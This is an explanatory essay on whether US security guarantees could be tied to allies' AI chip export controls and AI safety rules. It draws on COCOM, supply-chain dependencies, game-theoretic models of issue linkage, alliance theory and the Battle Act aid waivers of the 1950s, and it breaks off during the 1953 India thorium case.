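# Tying AI safety and compute controls to security alliances

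## Security guarantees, COCOM and the AI supply chain

Tying AI controls to security alliances means making American military protection, or the benefits that come with it, depend on how an ally handles advanced artificial intelligence. The United States would ask its allies to prevent a rival from getting AI chips and the machines that make them, and might also ask them to impose safety rules on their own AI developers. Political scientists call this kind of bargain issue linkage, because cooperation on one issue depends on conduct in another.

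American firms design most of the leading AI chips, but they cannot get them made without Dutch, Japanese, Taiwanese and South Korean firms. The United States helps defend all four places, which makes it tempting to tie AI safety and compute controls to security alliances. The approach also has a precedent in COCOM, an informal committee in Paris through which the United States and its allies restricted sales of strategic technology to communist states from 1949 to 1994.

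### What the guarantees promise

A security guarantee is a state's promise, set out in a treaty or established by long practice, to defend another state if it is attacked. Article 5 of NATO's *North Atlantic Treaty* (1949) treats an armed attack on one member in Europe or North America as an attack on all of them, and obliges each member to take "such action as it deems necessary, including the use of armed force". A member could in principle decide that little action is necessary, although people often describe the guarantee as automatic, as the law firm White & Case (2026) does in a paper on guarantees for Ukraine.

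The American treaties with South Korea (1953) and Japan (1960) promise even less. Each party recognises that an attack on the other would endanger its own peace and safety, and declares that it would act to meet the danger under its own constitutional processes. Neither treaty has a clause treating an attack on one party as an attack on all. In the Lieber Institute's *A Tale of Tenacity, Tensions, and Ambiguity* (2026), the legal scholar Erika de Wet reads this commitment as essentially a duty to consult and to consider a response. She thinks the vagueness feeds a "fear of abandonment" in virtually every American ally in the region.

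The bigger difference is that NATO has a council on which every member sits and an integrated military command. The Asian treaties have neither, as White & Case point out, and they exist mainly to protect the ally. A president who made the defence of the Netherlands depend on Dutch export policy would be altering a promise that every other NATO member has also made. Similar conditions on the defence of Japan or South Korea would be a matter between that country and the United States.

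Taiwan has no defense treaty with the United States. An earlier treaty took effect in 1955, but Washington gave notice to end it when it moved diplomatic recognition from Taipei to Beijing on 1 January 1979 (Congressional Research Service, *Taiwan*, 2026). Congress replaced it with the *Taiwan Relations Act* (1979), which directs the U.S. government to supply Taiwan with defensive arms and declares a policy of keeping the capacity to resist force against the island. If a threat arises, the president and Congress are to decide on "appropriate action" under constitutional processes.

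On paper, US security commitments to Taiwan and Japan differ less than one might expect. But the Taiwan Relations Act is a domestic US law. Taiwan is not a party to it, and Congress can amend it. The Act also does not commit the United States to fight, a deliberate omission usually called strategic ambiguity.

Even the supply of arms is less certain than the Taiwan Relations Act suggests. The Act says decisions on what to supply should be based "solely" on a judgment of Taiwan's needs. In May 2026, while in Beijing for a summit with Xi Jinping, President Trump said he was holding back a $14 billion arms package and called it "a very good negotiating chip" with China. Secretary of State Marco Rubio told Congress the next month that the package was still under review and that policy on Taiwan had not changed, according to the Congressional Research Service. An American president has therefore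 already treated part of Taiwan's protection as leverage, though over Beijing rather than Taipei.

### COCOM in outline

An export control is a legal requirement to obtain a licence before sending goods, software or know-how to a foreign country or person. Each member of the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (COCOM) had its own controls, and the committee existed to coordinate them against a common target, the country to which the allies deny technology. The allies' main target was the Soviet Union then and is China now.

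The best short description of how COCOM worked is *Multilateral Export Control Policy* (1979), which the Office of Technology Assessment, a research arm of the US Congress, wrote while the committee was still running. The founders agreed on the framework in secret in November 1949. COCOM began work on 1 January 1950 with seven members: the United States, Britain, France, Italy, the Netherlands, Belgium and Luxembourg. Norway, Denmark, Canada and West Germany joined within months, Portugal in 1952, and Japan, Greece and Turkey in 1953. Spain joined later. According to the political scientist Michael Mastanduno, Australia joined in April 1989, bringing the membership to seventeen.

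COCOM's seventeen members were all of NATO except Iceland, plus Japan and Australia, and every one had a defence treaty with the United States. This overlap suggests that protection and membership were connected, but a country could have an American guarantee without joining. Iceland was covered by NATO and stayed out, and South Korea had a treaty from 1953 but never joined.

COCOM had no treaty of its own, and the Office of Technology Assessment doubted that anyone had ever written down the founding understanding. Members wanted it that way because several European governments would have had trouble defending the embargo in public. West German officials thought the committee would probably collapse if national parliaments had to ratify it.

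COCOM's mid-level diplomats and technical specialists sat in continuous session in Paris and maintained three lists, covering munitions, atomic energy, and industrial goods with military uses. Once a week they considered requests for exceptions, which gave a member the others' permission to sell a listed item to the target. All decisions had to be unanimous, which in practice meant that no member objected. The National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991) distinguishes this from every member being enthusiastic. A single government could therefore block another's sale or keep a new item off the list.

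COCOM could not punish anyone. If a firm broke the rules, only national governments could punish it, each under its own laws. If a government breached or abandoned controls it had agreed to, the others could complain through diplomatic channels, and usually did so quietly.

The United States also used extraterritorial controls, which are national export rules that follow a product, or the technology inside it, to foreign firms in other countries. For example, a French company that had bought a controlled American product needed a new American licence before reselling it abroad. Galeev and Sastry note in *The Cold War History of Export Controls* that none of the other sixteen COCOM members imposed anything like this.

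With the Cold War over, the members shut COCOM down on 31 March 1994, and a looser body, the Wassenaar Arrangement, followed.

### Who holds the AI supply chain

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Training and running them takes compute, meaning chips and data centres. No country makes leading AI chips on its own.

In outline, a company such as Nvidia uses specialised software to design a processor. A contract manufacturer, or foundry, then builds the circuits on silicon wafers. The foundry needs lithography machines, which project the circuit pattern onto the wafer with light. It also needs many other tools to deposit, etch, clean and inspect thin layers of material, as well as very pure chemicals. The finished processor goes into a package beside stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which supply data fast enough to keep it busy.

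| Step | Who holds it | American defence tie |
|---|---|---|
| Chip design and design software | United States (Nvidia for chips, Synopsys and Cadence for software) | Home territory |
| Most advanced lithography | Netherlands (ASML), with German optics | NATO |
| Other chipmaking tools | United States and Japan (Tokyo Electron, among others) | 1960 treaty with Japan |
| Specialised materials | Japan above all | 1960 treaty with Japan |
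| Fabrication of advanced AI chips | Taiwan (TSMC) | No treaty; Taiwan Relations Act |
| High-bandwidth memory | South Korea (SK Hynix and Samsung), with some from the United States (Micron) | 1953 treaty with South Korea |

ASML's position is the most extreme. *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority to Implement AI and Semiconductor Export Controls*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, explains that ASML is the only company in the world that makes the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines needed for cutting-edge AI chips. Fabrication is the awkward row in the table, though, because every leading chip designer depends on fabrication in Taiwan, to which the United States has made the weakest security commitment.

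This spread of firms is why American controls leak when the United States acts alone. If Washington forbids an American toolmaker to sell a machine to China and a Japanese competitor makes a similar one, the sale goes to the competitor. CSIS also describes how Chinese firms obtained controlled American equipment and spare parts without a licence by going through partners headquartered in other countries. Eric Hirschhorn, a former head of the American export-control agency, compared unilateral controls to "damming half the river", a remark that Galeev and Sastry quote with approval.

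Because American technology is in nearly everything in the AI supply chain, Washington can extend its rules to foreign products, and it has done so on a large scale since 2022. *Hard Then, Harder Now*, a 2025 article in the Texas National Security Review, credits American dominance in design software and chipmaking equipment with letting US rules reach exports to China from Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, though it is otherwise sceptical that such pressure can last. These rules let Washington threaten penalties, but they don't give it customs officers in Taiwan. Somebody still has to inspect shipments and check who the customer really is, and mostly that has to happen on allied soil. According to Galeev and Sastry, TSMC may have made millions of restricted AI chips for the Chinese company Huawei while American rules forbade it.

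### Three different requests

"Cooperation on AI" can mean quite different things to the ally that has to provide it.

Denial is the request closest to COCOM's work. An ally agrees to withhold chips, chipmaking tools or related know-how from the target. Exporters bear the cost because they lose customers, so the cost varies by country. A country with no chip industry gives up almost nothing, while the Netherlands puts a large part of ASML's business at risk.

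Guarding means protecting what the ally already has, mainly its data centres full of advanced chips and its model weights, the numbers that training produces and that make up the finished model. A thief who copies the weights gets the model without paying to train it. In January 2025 the US Commerce Department brought model weights under export control for the first time, according to CSIS, in a framework that the Trump administration dropped within months. COCOM did something partly similar in its later years, when it asked countries outside the committee to verify deliveries, control re-exports and cooperate in checks after shipment, so that goods sold to a friendly buyer would stay with that buyer.

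Safety rules are obligations on a member's own AI developers, such as testing models for dangerous abilities before release or keeping training within agreed limits. A duty to secure model weights is both a safety rule and a form of guarding, because it binds domestic firms even when its purpose is to keep a rival from stealing their work. COCOM governed members' sales to communist countries and had no comparable rules on what members built for themselves. Safety rules would also affect different countries than export controls do. Most companies that build frontier models are American, so the United States, as the state offering protection, would have to restrain its own industry first. ASML's machines have no bearing on whether a French or British developer tests its models properly.

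The Cold War record is therefore direct evidence about denial but weaker evidence about guarding. On safety rules, it can show little beyond how allies behave under American pressure.

### Four ways to tie the knot

The tie between protection and AI policy can also be tighter or looser. A tight tie is a written condition in a law or agreement that specifies the conduct required and the consequences of a breach. A 1951 American law set such a condition on foreign aid, requiring it to stop for any country that shipped restricted goods to the communist bloc.

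In a club, by contrast, members accept common rules and get a seat, a vote and easier trade with one another, while outsiders get none of these. COCOM was this kind of club, though it avoided publicity.

Under tiered access, a country receives benefits in steps as its conduct improves. The United States tried this in the 1980s with states outside COCOM, and the National Academies list the results country by country. By the end of 1990, Finland and Switzerland, both neutral, each had eight of the nine licensing privileges on offer, and Singapore had two. South Korea, an American ally for nearly four decades, signed an agreement in 1987, but its parliament ratified it only in 1989 and its first privileges were not due until late 1990. The rewards evidently depended on a country's export controls, regardless of its place in the alliance system. They were also modest, since most other COCOM members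 hardly restricted trade with these countries anyway, so staying out carried "no real penalty".

The loosest way to tie a security guarantee to export controls is through an unstated expectation. The Office of Technology Assessment traces Japan's willingness to follow COCOM's rules partly to American aid and partly to the American military "umbrella", but it cites no document that made this protection conditional on compliance. The expectation's influence is hard to judge, because Japan had its own disputes with the Soviet Union over territory and fishing and might have followed the rules anyway.

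A country can lose a security guarantee by defying an expectation that it never agreed to in writing. In 1986 the United States suspended its defence treaty obligations to New Zealand, which had refused to let nuclear-armed or nuclear-powered American warships into its ports. The treaty made no provision for suspension, and Washington never gave a legal basis for it, as de Wet recounts in her essay for the Lieber Institute. That dispute was about warships, however, which are much closer to the core of what a military alliance does than chip sales or model testing.

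Can American protection hold allies to a common AI policy through any of these ties? If so, would it work only for keeping chips and tools from China, or also for safety rules that members, including the United States, would have to accept at home?

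## How linking two agreements can strengthen or endanger both

No court will stop a government from breaking an agreement not to sell chipmaking tools to China. Agreements between states last only while each member expects to lose more than it would gain by breaking them. Economists analyse them as repeated games, in which the same players face the same choice again and again and can punish earlier breaches. If the agreement is tied to American protection, an ally that breaks it also risks losing that protection.

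### The ally's choice

Suppose an ally decides each year whether to keep to the controls or break them. Breaking them earns it a one-time profit, *g*, from selling to the target before anyone reacts. The losses come afterwards and recur every year.

If an ally stops enforcing the controls, the other members stop too, so one thing it loses is *c*, the yearly value it gets from a working system of controls. In return, it avoids *r*, the harm that the target does to countries that enforce the controls, for instance when China shuts their firms out of its market.

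Linkage adds another penalty for the breach. With probability *p*, the protector responds by withdrawing its guarantee, which would be worth *s* a year to an ally that believed in it completely. Few allies do, so *s* must be multiplied by *q*, the ally's estimate of the probability that the protector would fight.

Losses in the future also count for less than money now. If a loss next year matters δ times as much as the same loss today, then losing 1 in every future year adds up to δ + δ² + δ³ and so on, which comes to δ/(1−δ). The ally therefore complies if

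g ≤ δ/(1−δ) × (c − r + pqs)

*Trade Policy, Cross-border Externalities and Lobbies* (Limão, 2002) applies a condition of the same form to trade and environmental agreements. The gain from cheating once must not exceed the discounted value of continued cooperation.

As an invented example, let δ be 0.9, so that δ/(1−δ) is 9, and let *g* be 15, *c* 1 and *s* 10. This ally values protection ten times as much as the controls. Without linkage or retaliation, it gains 15 from a breach and loses 9 in the long run, so it sells. The table gives the smallest *p* at which it would not sell.

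| Situation | r | q | Smallest p that secures compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| No retaliation, full trust in the guarantee | 0 | 1 | 0.067 |
| The target retaliates | 0.5 | 1 | 0.117 |
| The target retaliates and the ally half trusts the guarantee | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.233 |
| The target retaliates and the other members keep their controls after the breach | 0.5 | 1 | 0.217 |

The top row shows why linkage is attractive. Protection is worth so much that a one-in-fifteen chance of losing it is enough to save an agreement that would otherwise fail.

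The bottom row covers a problem that Limão raises about greenhouse gases. If countries A and B agree to cut emissions, country C benefits without doing anything. Chip controls are similar. If everyone else keeps restricting sales to China, an ally that defects still gets most of the benefit of a weaker China, so *c* drops out of its calculation and only the threat to its protection can deter it from defecting.

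An ally's trust in the American guarantee matters as much as the threat of losing it, because *p* and *q* multiply. When the target retaliates, their product must be at least about 0.117 for the ally to keep the controls. An ally that puts the chance of real American help below about 12 percent will therefore break the controls even if doing so is certain to end the guarantee.

The two numbers are also unlikely to be independent. An ally told that its protection is conditional may suspect that there are other conditions too. Suppose Washington raises *p* from 0.117 to 0.2 with a public warning, but the warning halves the ally's trust. The product falls to 0.1, so an ally that was complying now has reason to sell.

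### Whether anyone would carry out the threat

All of this depends on the ally's estimate of *p*. That estimate may be close to zero, because withdrawing protection also hurts the protector.

*The Security Dilemma in Alliance Politics* (Snyder, 1984) distinguishes direct from indirect dependence. Western Europe depended directly on the United States for its defence. The United States did not need Europeans to defend American soil, but it depended on them indirectly because it wanted to contain Soviet power. If the United States had carried out a threat to abandon West Germany over an export licence, the Soviet Union would have gained much more than it could have from the export. Snyder thought that NATO members had little fear of abandonment for structural reasons like this, and that this helped explain why they kept quarrelling with one another.

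The AI supply chain makes the problem worse. An American president who left Taiwan undefended because chips had leaked to China would put the chip factories within China's reach. In general, the allies whose cooperation on chips matters most are also the ones the United States most needs to keep.

Timing also weakens the threat, because a protector decides whether to punish only after the sale has happened. By then, both governments would usually do better with an apology and stricter licensing than with a broken alliance, and an ally that foresees this will discount the threat. Limão assumes that governments will carry out the punishment, but concedes in a footnote that they might not. Limão expects that allowing for this would weaken linked and unlinked agreements alike and leave the comparison between them roughly unchanged. That seems reasonable for tariffs and pollution taxes, but it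 is harder to accept for an alliance, where the linked punishment hurts the punisher far more than the ordinary one of resuming sales to the target.

A protector might still go through with it as a warning to others. But the other allies would learn both that breaches are heavily punished and that American guarantees can be revoked, so their *q* would fall too.

Even so, *p* is not zero everywhere. The United States suspended its obligations to New Zealand in 1986. This did the United States little harm, since New Zealand was small and far from any front line. Washington has also threatened to withdraw protection from allies to stop them building nuclear weapons, but that issue matters much more to U.S. survival than a shipment of lithography parts.

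A smaller threat may work better than a big one. In the second row of the table, the ally complies if it expects to lose about 1.17 a year in protection. A 12 percent chance of losing the whole guarantee is enough, but so is the certain loss of a lesser benefit worth as much, such as priority in arms deliveries. The protector can withdraw a lesser benefit without inviting an invasion, and restore it later. The 1951 aid law threatened to stop aid, which has the further advantage of saving the donor money.

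### Abandonment and entrapment

Snyder's article is best known for describing two fears, abandonment and entrapment, terms Snyder credits to Michael Mandelbaum. *Navigating the Twin Risks in Alliance Security Dilemma* (Peh, Park and Paik, 2026) defines abandonment as an ally's leaving the alliance or withholding support. Entrapment is getting involved in an ally's conflict despite having little or no stake in it. Reducing one risk tends to increase the other. For example, a state that backs its ally firmly is less likely to lose it but more likely to end up in its wars.

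These definitions are about war, but they apply fairly well to export controls. A Dutch or South Korean government that refuses an American request risks losing some American support. If it agrees, it joins an economic fight with China that Washington chose. In the model, *pqs* is the loss from abandonment and *r* is the loss from entrapment. Increasing the American threat gives the ally more to fear without removing *r*, so both choices still carry risk.

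The protector also faces a dilemma. Snyder observes that a weak, ambiguous commitment gives a state more bargaining power over its ally, while a firm, explicit one gives it more leverage over its adversary. Washington would want Taipei to be unsure of American help in order to get concessions on chips, but it would want Beijing to be sure of that help in order to deter an attack. It can try to send each capital a different message, but Snyder warns that diplomatic leaks limit how far the messages can differ, and any doubt Washington creates in Taipei is likely to reach Beijing.

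Bargaining power also doesn't simply follow size. Before the First World War, France strengthened its alliance with Russia by increasing its own commitment, but strengthened its tie with Britain by getting a firmer British commitment. Snyder's explanation is that France needed Russia more than Russia needed France, while Britain needed France more than France needed Britain. An ally is in a stronger position than its army would suggest if it makes something the protector can't get elsewhere, as the Netherlands does with ASML's machines.

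Weaker allies often fear both risks at once. Peh and colleagues studied how South Korea coped with them in three crises between the United States and North Korea, in 1993–94, 2002–05 and 2017–18. They describe three methods: consulting inside the alliance, gathering support from other countries, and approaching the adversary directly. They leave out threats to quit the alliance because states seldom make them and highly dependent states hardly can. They also mention that Japan sent money but refused to send combat troops in response to the First Gulf War.

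This suggests that allies have options between complying and defecting. An ally under pressure over chips can accept the principle and haggle over the list, or announce a rule and enforce it slowly, while continuing to talk to Beijing. This may be hard to punish because deliberate licensing delays look much like ordinary ones. Peh and colleagues selected crises in which South Korea was trying to manage both risks, so their cases show how an ally can do this, but not how often allies do.

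The protector can also be entrapped in an ally's conflict. The Strategist's *How allies pull the US toward nuclear conflict* (2025) notes that critics accused the United States of fighting someone else's war after American forces joined Israel's strikes on Iran's nuclear facilities in June 2025. If China retaliates against an ally for enforcing controls that Washington demanded in exchange for protection, the ally will have a strong claim to American help.

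### Where the extra enforcement comes from

The economics of cartels explains when a threat to one agreement can help sustain another. Bernheim and Whinston (1990), in *Multimarket Contact and Collusive Behavior*, studied when competing in several markets at once helps firms keep prices high. It can help when the fear of retaliation is stronger than necessary in one market and too weak in another. If firms respond to a price cut in any market by retaliating in all of them, the surplus deterrence in one market can cover the shortfall in the other.

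Thomas (1998), in *Multimarket Contact and Imperfect Information*, gives an example with two firms selling identical goods. Each firm gets half the monopoly profit in every period if both cooperate. A firm that undercuts its rival gets all of the profit once and nothing afterwards, so cooperation requires a discount factor δ of at least 0.5. The future counts for less in a second market, where the discount factor is δ², so cooperation there requires a δ of at least 0.707. Thomas calculates that if the two markets are pooled, cooperation in both requires a δ of only 0.618. Firms with a δ of 0.65 could therefore cooperate in both markets if they linked them, but only in the first if they kept them separate.

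Pooling does not help if there is no surplus to move from one market to another. When the firms and markets are all alike, cooperation is sustainable either in every market or in none, and combining identical conditions does not change that. Thomas notes that Bernheim and Whinston called this an "irrelevance result".

In the bargain over AI, the surplus has to come from the alliance itself. Allies are also tempted to cheat on the alliance, for example by spending less on defence or refusing to host bases. In the earlier example with invented numbers, assuming no retaliation and a punishment that is certain and fully believed, the ally loses 90 if it loses protection for ever. Breaking the controls would gain it 15 and lose it 9, so the controls are 6 short of holding.

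If the ally would gain 80 by shirking its alliance duties, 10 less than it would lose, linkage works, because cheating on both agreements would gain it 95 and lose it 99. But if shirking would gain it 88, only 2 less than it would lose, cheating on both would gain it 103 and still lose it 99. Linkage then leads an ally that would have broken only the controls to break both agreements.

Limão explains that when two agreements are linked, a government that decides to cheat on one expects punishment under both, so it may as well cheat on both. The surplus is probably large for a country such as South Korea, which has a hostile neighbour and few alternatives to American protection. It could be small for a European country that is already arguing with Washington over defence spending.

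A surplus can also be used only once. An American president who is already using the security guarantee to extract higher defence spending or better trade terms can't use the same fear of abandonment again to win concessions on chips.

Limão's main result is that linking two independent policies, where the level of one has no effect on the payoff from the other, can only reallocate enforcement. Linkage increases cooperation on the issue that was harder to enforce and reduces it on the issue that was easier. Limão's examples of unrelated policies are tariffs on cars and rules on whaling. Limão also cites some laboratory support, an experiment by Phillips and Mason (1992) in which linking two markets raised cooperation in one and lowered it in the other. Applied to the AI bargain, this result implies that linkage would improve chip controls but somewhat weaken the alliance.

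Linkage creates new enforcement when a country gains less from cheating on both agreements than the two separate gains combined, and losing both does it more harm than the two separate losses combined. Denying chips to China may meet this condition in East Asia. If Japan helped arm China with advanced AI and then lost American protection, it would face a stronger rival on its own, which is worse than either misfortune by itself would suggest. The interaction is weaker for the Netherlands, whose main military worry is Russia. Safety rules look more like the whaling case, because requiring a company to test its models before release has hardly any connection with whether the United States would defend the company's home country.

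When many countries are involved, a compulsory link may also affect who can take part. In *Issue linkage and issue tie-in in multilateral negotiations*, Conconi and Perroni model countries that can sign separate agreements with different partners on different issues, and ask what happens if every agreement has to cover several issues. They find that this requirement makes multilateral cooperation easier in some cases but not in others. A country willing to control chip exports but not to join an American alliance could sign an agreement on exports alone, but would have to refuse one that combined the two.

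### Breaches that nobody intended

The analysis so far has assumed that both the ally and its protector know whether the ally is cheating. Export control violations are less clear-cut. Restricted chips can reach China without any government having decided to send them, because a distributor lied about its customer or a firm misread a rule. The chips that TSMC may have made for Huawei show how large such a breach could be.

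Thomas illustrates the effect on linked agreements with an example of two markets. Each has a one-in-four chance of a bad shock that looks just like cheating, and firms respond to any apparent cheating by ending cooperation for good. If the markets are separate, the probability that cooperation breaks down in both is 1/16. If a shock in either market ends cooperation in both, that probability rises to 7/16. Linking the markets leaves the chance that both survive at 9/16, but removes the possibility of losing one and keeping the other.

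The same thing can happen to an alliance. Suppose that accidental breaches occur in 20 percent of years, that the protector can't tell them from deliberate ones, and that it withdraws its guarantee after a breach with probability 0.117, as in the second row of the table. The yearly risk to the alliance is 0.2 × 0.117, or about 2.3 percent. Over 20 years, the chance that an accidental breach ends the alliance is about 38 percent.

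An ally that only half trusts the guarantee requires a stronger threat, 0.233, which raises the 20-year risk of destroying the alliance by mistake to about 62 percent. The risk of accidents also weakens the threat. With a yearly accident risk of 2.3 percent, protection is worth about 73 to the ally over the long run rather than 90, so the ally has less to lose from cheating on purpose.

If the protector forgave every breach that an ally described as an accident, allies would describe every breach that way. In Thomas's model, price wars have to break out from time to time even though no firm cheats, because otherwise secret price-cutting would be profitable. But the firms can limit the punishment to what is needed to deter cheating. Inspections would also help, by making it easier to tell a smuggler from a complicit ministry. And if the penalty for a breach were the suspension of a licence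 privilege rather than of the guarantee, a mistake would give the allies a bad year but wouldn't end the alliance.

Thomas also finds that linking a fully transparent market with a very noisy one may be worse than keeping them apart, because frequent shocks in the noisy market destabilise the transparent one. The proposal here is worryingly similar, because it is much easier to observe whether an ally hosts American troops than where its chips end up.

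### Evidence from past alliances

Statistical evidence on issue linkage is scarce, partly because failed negotiations, unlike successful ones, often leave little record. To address this, Poast (2012), in *Does Issue Linkage Work?*, collected failed attempts to form European alliances and combined them with a database of the alliances that states did form. Poast then matched negotiations in which one side offered trade cooperation with similar negotiations in which nobody did.

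Poast's dissertation, *Issue Linkage and International Cooperation*, estimates that an offer of trade cooperation made agreement 36 percentage points more likely between 1860 and 1945. However, diplomatic histories may have left out some offers made in talks that collapsed, and allowing for these lowers the largest plausible effect to 23 points.

The evidence for this comes from few cases. The dataset covers 308 negotiations from 1815 to 1945, of which 127 failed. Only 20 included any offer of trade or aid, and 12 of those offers concerned trade. For 1815 to 1859, before free-trade treaties became a normal part of European diplomacy, the same method suggests that offering trade reduced the chance of agreement by 51 percentage points. That estimate rests on very few cases, but it fits the idea that linkage helps only if the other side wants what is offered.

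Poast's result is encouraging for getting an AI bargain signed, but it doesn't cover what happens afterwards. It also concerns offers, which are easier to accept than threats. Those offers used trade to secure a military alliance, whereas the United States would use a military alliance to secure restrictions on trade.

*Can Issue Linkage Improve Treaty Credibility?* (Poast 2013) addresses enforcement more directly by studying buffer states, which lie between two rivals that are fighting or have recently fought. Allies are often reluctant to stand by these states because invasion is so likely. According to the dissertation, buffer states in alliances with trade provisions suffered fewer invasions and occupations than other buffer states, and fewer opportunistic violations of the alliance terms by their allies.

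This is evidence about how governments behave after they sign, though a sceptic could reply that they add trade provisions to the alliances they already intend to keep. Even at face value, it suggests that economic ties make a protector more reliable, whereas the American plan needs protection to make the ally more reliable about its exports. The finding still bears on *q*, because if shared trade in chips gives the United States another reason to defend an ally, the ally may trust the guarantee more and so have more to lose.

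Poast's later book instead emphasizes agreement on war plans. According to reviewers for ISSF, a forum on international security, the book argues that alliance talks tend to succeed when the parties agree on which countries to target in a war and how, and tend to fail when they disagree about this and have attractive alternatives. If export controls work similarly, agreement about the danger from China would matter more than whatever else Washington offered.

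In *Linkage Diplomacy*, Davis (2008) finds that Britain gave Japan favourable economic treatment to strengthen their alliance, which lasted from 1902 to 1923. As the two countries came to compete economically, Britain found it harder to grant one-sided benefits. In tariff negotiations, where business interests had more influence, Britain used the alliance as leverage to make Japan reciprocate.

Davis argues that domestic politics limits what governments can link, and that involving a legislature pushes them towards using security ties for economic gain. This would be a problem for an American policy on AI, because even if members of Congress like attaching conditions to protection, the firms and voters who lobby them would often prefer conditions about market access. Those conditions would use up the leverage needed for chip controls.

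Economic linkage was not the main reason for the alliance either. Daniels, Hunter and colleagues (2003), in *Studies in the Anglo-Japanese alliance (1902-1923)*, treat economic factors as secondary in its formation. Before going to war with Russia, Japan hoped to raise £20 million in London with a British government guarantee and asked what Britain's attitude would be if war came. Lord Lansdowne, the foreign secretary, replied with a military promise rather than a financial one. The historian Best reports that he pledged to honour the treaty if another power joined Russia's side.

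Davis's case shows a government using an alliance as leverage over a partner's trade policy, which Poast's statistics cannot show. But the government used that leverage to negotiate better tariff terms, not to threaten to leave Japan undefended if it later broke a promise, so the case gives no direct measure of *p*. The fate of the alliance also depended heavily on a third country. NACBS's *An Impossible Position* quotes a War Office letter of February 1920, which advised that not antagonising America must be the dominating factor in any decision on renewal. On that view, Japanese tariff concessions could have done little to save the alliance.

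## American aid tied to trade controls in the 1950s

Between 1948 and 1951, Congress passed a series of laws that made American aid depend on what the recipient sold to the Soviet bloc. These laws are the closest precedent for tying protection to technology controls, though none of them provided for suspending NATO's Article 5 over an export. Aid should have been easier to withdraw than a promise to fight, but American presidents repeatedly found reasons to continue it.

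### From the Marshall Plan to the Battle Act

The Marshall Plan, which helped pay for Western Europe's reconstruction, came with a fairly narrow trade condition. Section 117(d) of the Foreign Assistance Act of 1948 directed the plan's administrator to withhold supplies, as far as practicable, if a recipient would use them to make goods for Eastern Europe that the United States would not license for export there. For example, if Washington refused to license a type of machine tool for Poland, the administrator was supposed to refuse American steel to a French firm making the same tool for a Polish customer. France would lose that steel but keep the rest of its aid.

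Congress wanted harsher terms once American soldiers were fighting in Korea. A clause in a 1951 spending law, known as the Kem Amendment, stopped economic aid to any country that sold arms to the Soviet bloc, or sold it anything that might be used to make arms or that the United States itself would not ship there. Each recipient had to certify every month that it had sold none of these things, as President Truman explained in a statement (Truman Library, 1951). The National Security Council could grant exceptions, and the amendment did not affect military aid.

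In October 1951 the U.S. Congress replaced both provisions with the Mutual Defense Assistance Control Act, usually called the Battle Act after Representative Laurie Battle of Alabama. The House approved it unanimously and the Senate by 55 to 16, according to an *Editorial Note* from the State Department's Office of the Historian.

The new law covered military aid too. It gave an administrator 30 days to decide, after consulting the departments concerned, which goods other countries should embargo. Starting 60 days after that decision, any aid recipient that "knowingly permits" a shipment of those goods to the Soviet bloc, however small, could lose all its military, economic and financial assistance. The first list took effect on 24 January 1952. The president's options for responding to a breach depended on the goods involved.

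| Goods | What happened to the country's aid |
|---|---|
| Arms, ammunition, implements of war and atomic energy materials (Title I, Category A) | All aid ended, and the president had no power to continue it |
| Petroleum, strategic transport materials and the most important inputs for making arms (Title I, Category B) | All aid ended unless the president found that this would clearly harm American security |
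| Other goods that the administrator thought countries should control, such as rubber (Title II) | All aid ended if the president found that the country was not cooperating effectively or was withholding information |

Before waiving the penalty for Category B goods, the president had to get the administrator's advice and consider the recipient country's contribution to the common defence, its need for imports from the Soviet bloc, the quality of its export controls, and the importance of the aid to American security.

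The president also had to explain each waiver immediately to six congressional committees, then review it every quarter and send them an analysis of the country's trade with the bloc. The administrator had to report to Congress at least every six months on how foreign governments were running their controls. A country that lost its aid could get it back only after the president determined that it had taken adequate steps to ensure full compliance.

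### Fifteen waivers

Truman and his successor, Dwight Eisenhower, used the waiver at least six times in the law's first two years or so, often for several countries at once.

| Date | Countries that kept their aid | What they had shipped |
|---|---|---|
| April 1952 | Netherlands | Oil-drilling equipment to Poland |
| June 1952 | Italy | A grinding machine to Romania |
| July 1952 | Denmark | A tanker to the Soviet Union |
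| December 1952 | Britain, France, Italy | $2.5 million of machinery, bearings, metals and other goods |
| August 1953 | Britain, France, Norway, West Germany | Category B goods |
| March 1954 | Britain, Denmark, France, Italy, Norway | About $6 million of strategic goods |

The details of the last group come from an undated Time report that fits the waivers of March 1954. Altogether, the two presidents decided at least 15 times to continue a country's aid. These decisions covered seven countries, all members of COCOM.

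The government considered ending aid to Denmark, which had delivered its tanker over strong American objections. In early July 1952, intelligence agencies estimated the consequences of ending the aid, according to the CIA's *Agency Views on SE-31* (1952). Truman waived the penalty later that month, arguing in a letter in the Truman Library (1952) that a cutoff would weaken Atlantic unity and so serve Soviet policy.

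Truman's longest explanation is a letter of 30 December 1952 about Britain, France and Italy, also in the Truman Library. All the shipments so far had been made under contracts that predated the American list. Eastern European countries had often already delivered timber, grain and coal in exchange for machinery they had not yet received. Western European governments argued that breaking these contracts would support communist propaganda about Western bad faith.

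Truman could have avoided the problem by deciding that the law did not apply because these governments had given their permission before the list took effect. The administrator, Averell Harriman, rejected that interpretation and Truman agreed with him, so every delivery under an old contract required a waiver.

In arguing for an exception, Truman wrote that cutting off aid would endanger a $25 billion investment over $2.5 million of goods that had already been shipped. The United States had given Western Europe about $25.8 billion in economic and military aid since the Second World War, and Britain and France accounted for about four-fifths of European NATO members' defence spending.

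The sums involved stayed small. The Foreign Operations Administration, which ran the Battle Act, reported in *East-West Trade Trends*, submitted to Congress in May 1954, that aid recipients had knowingly allowed about $15 million of embargoed shipments in 1952 and 1953. This was a little over half a percent of everything non-communist countries sold to the Soviet bloc in those years. Old contracts accounted for 74 percent of the shipments. The remaining $4 million or so must have been new business, which is harder to excuse, but no country lost its aid over either kind of shipment.

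### A shipment the president could not waive

In July 1953 an Indian company sold China one or two tons of thorium nitrate under an export license from the Indian government. Manufacturers used the chemical in gas lamps, but it was also on the American list of atomic energy materials. Prime Minister Nehru said that India could not recover the cargo, and that domestic politics and relations with China would have prevented it from doing so anyway. The law allowed no waiver in this case, and on a plain reading it required the United States to end all aid to India.

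In *Shipment by India to Communist China of Item Embargoed Under Battle Act* (1953), Assistant Secretaries of State Byroade and Waugh recommended finding that India had not "knowingly permitted" the shipment. They pointed out that the finance minister had taken no part in the licensing decision, that the foreign secretary claimed not to have understood the law's full implications, and that an official of India's atomic energy commission said the sale had violated his orders. They also suggested buying India's thorium, at a premium if necessary, and secretly informing the relevant members of Congress.

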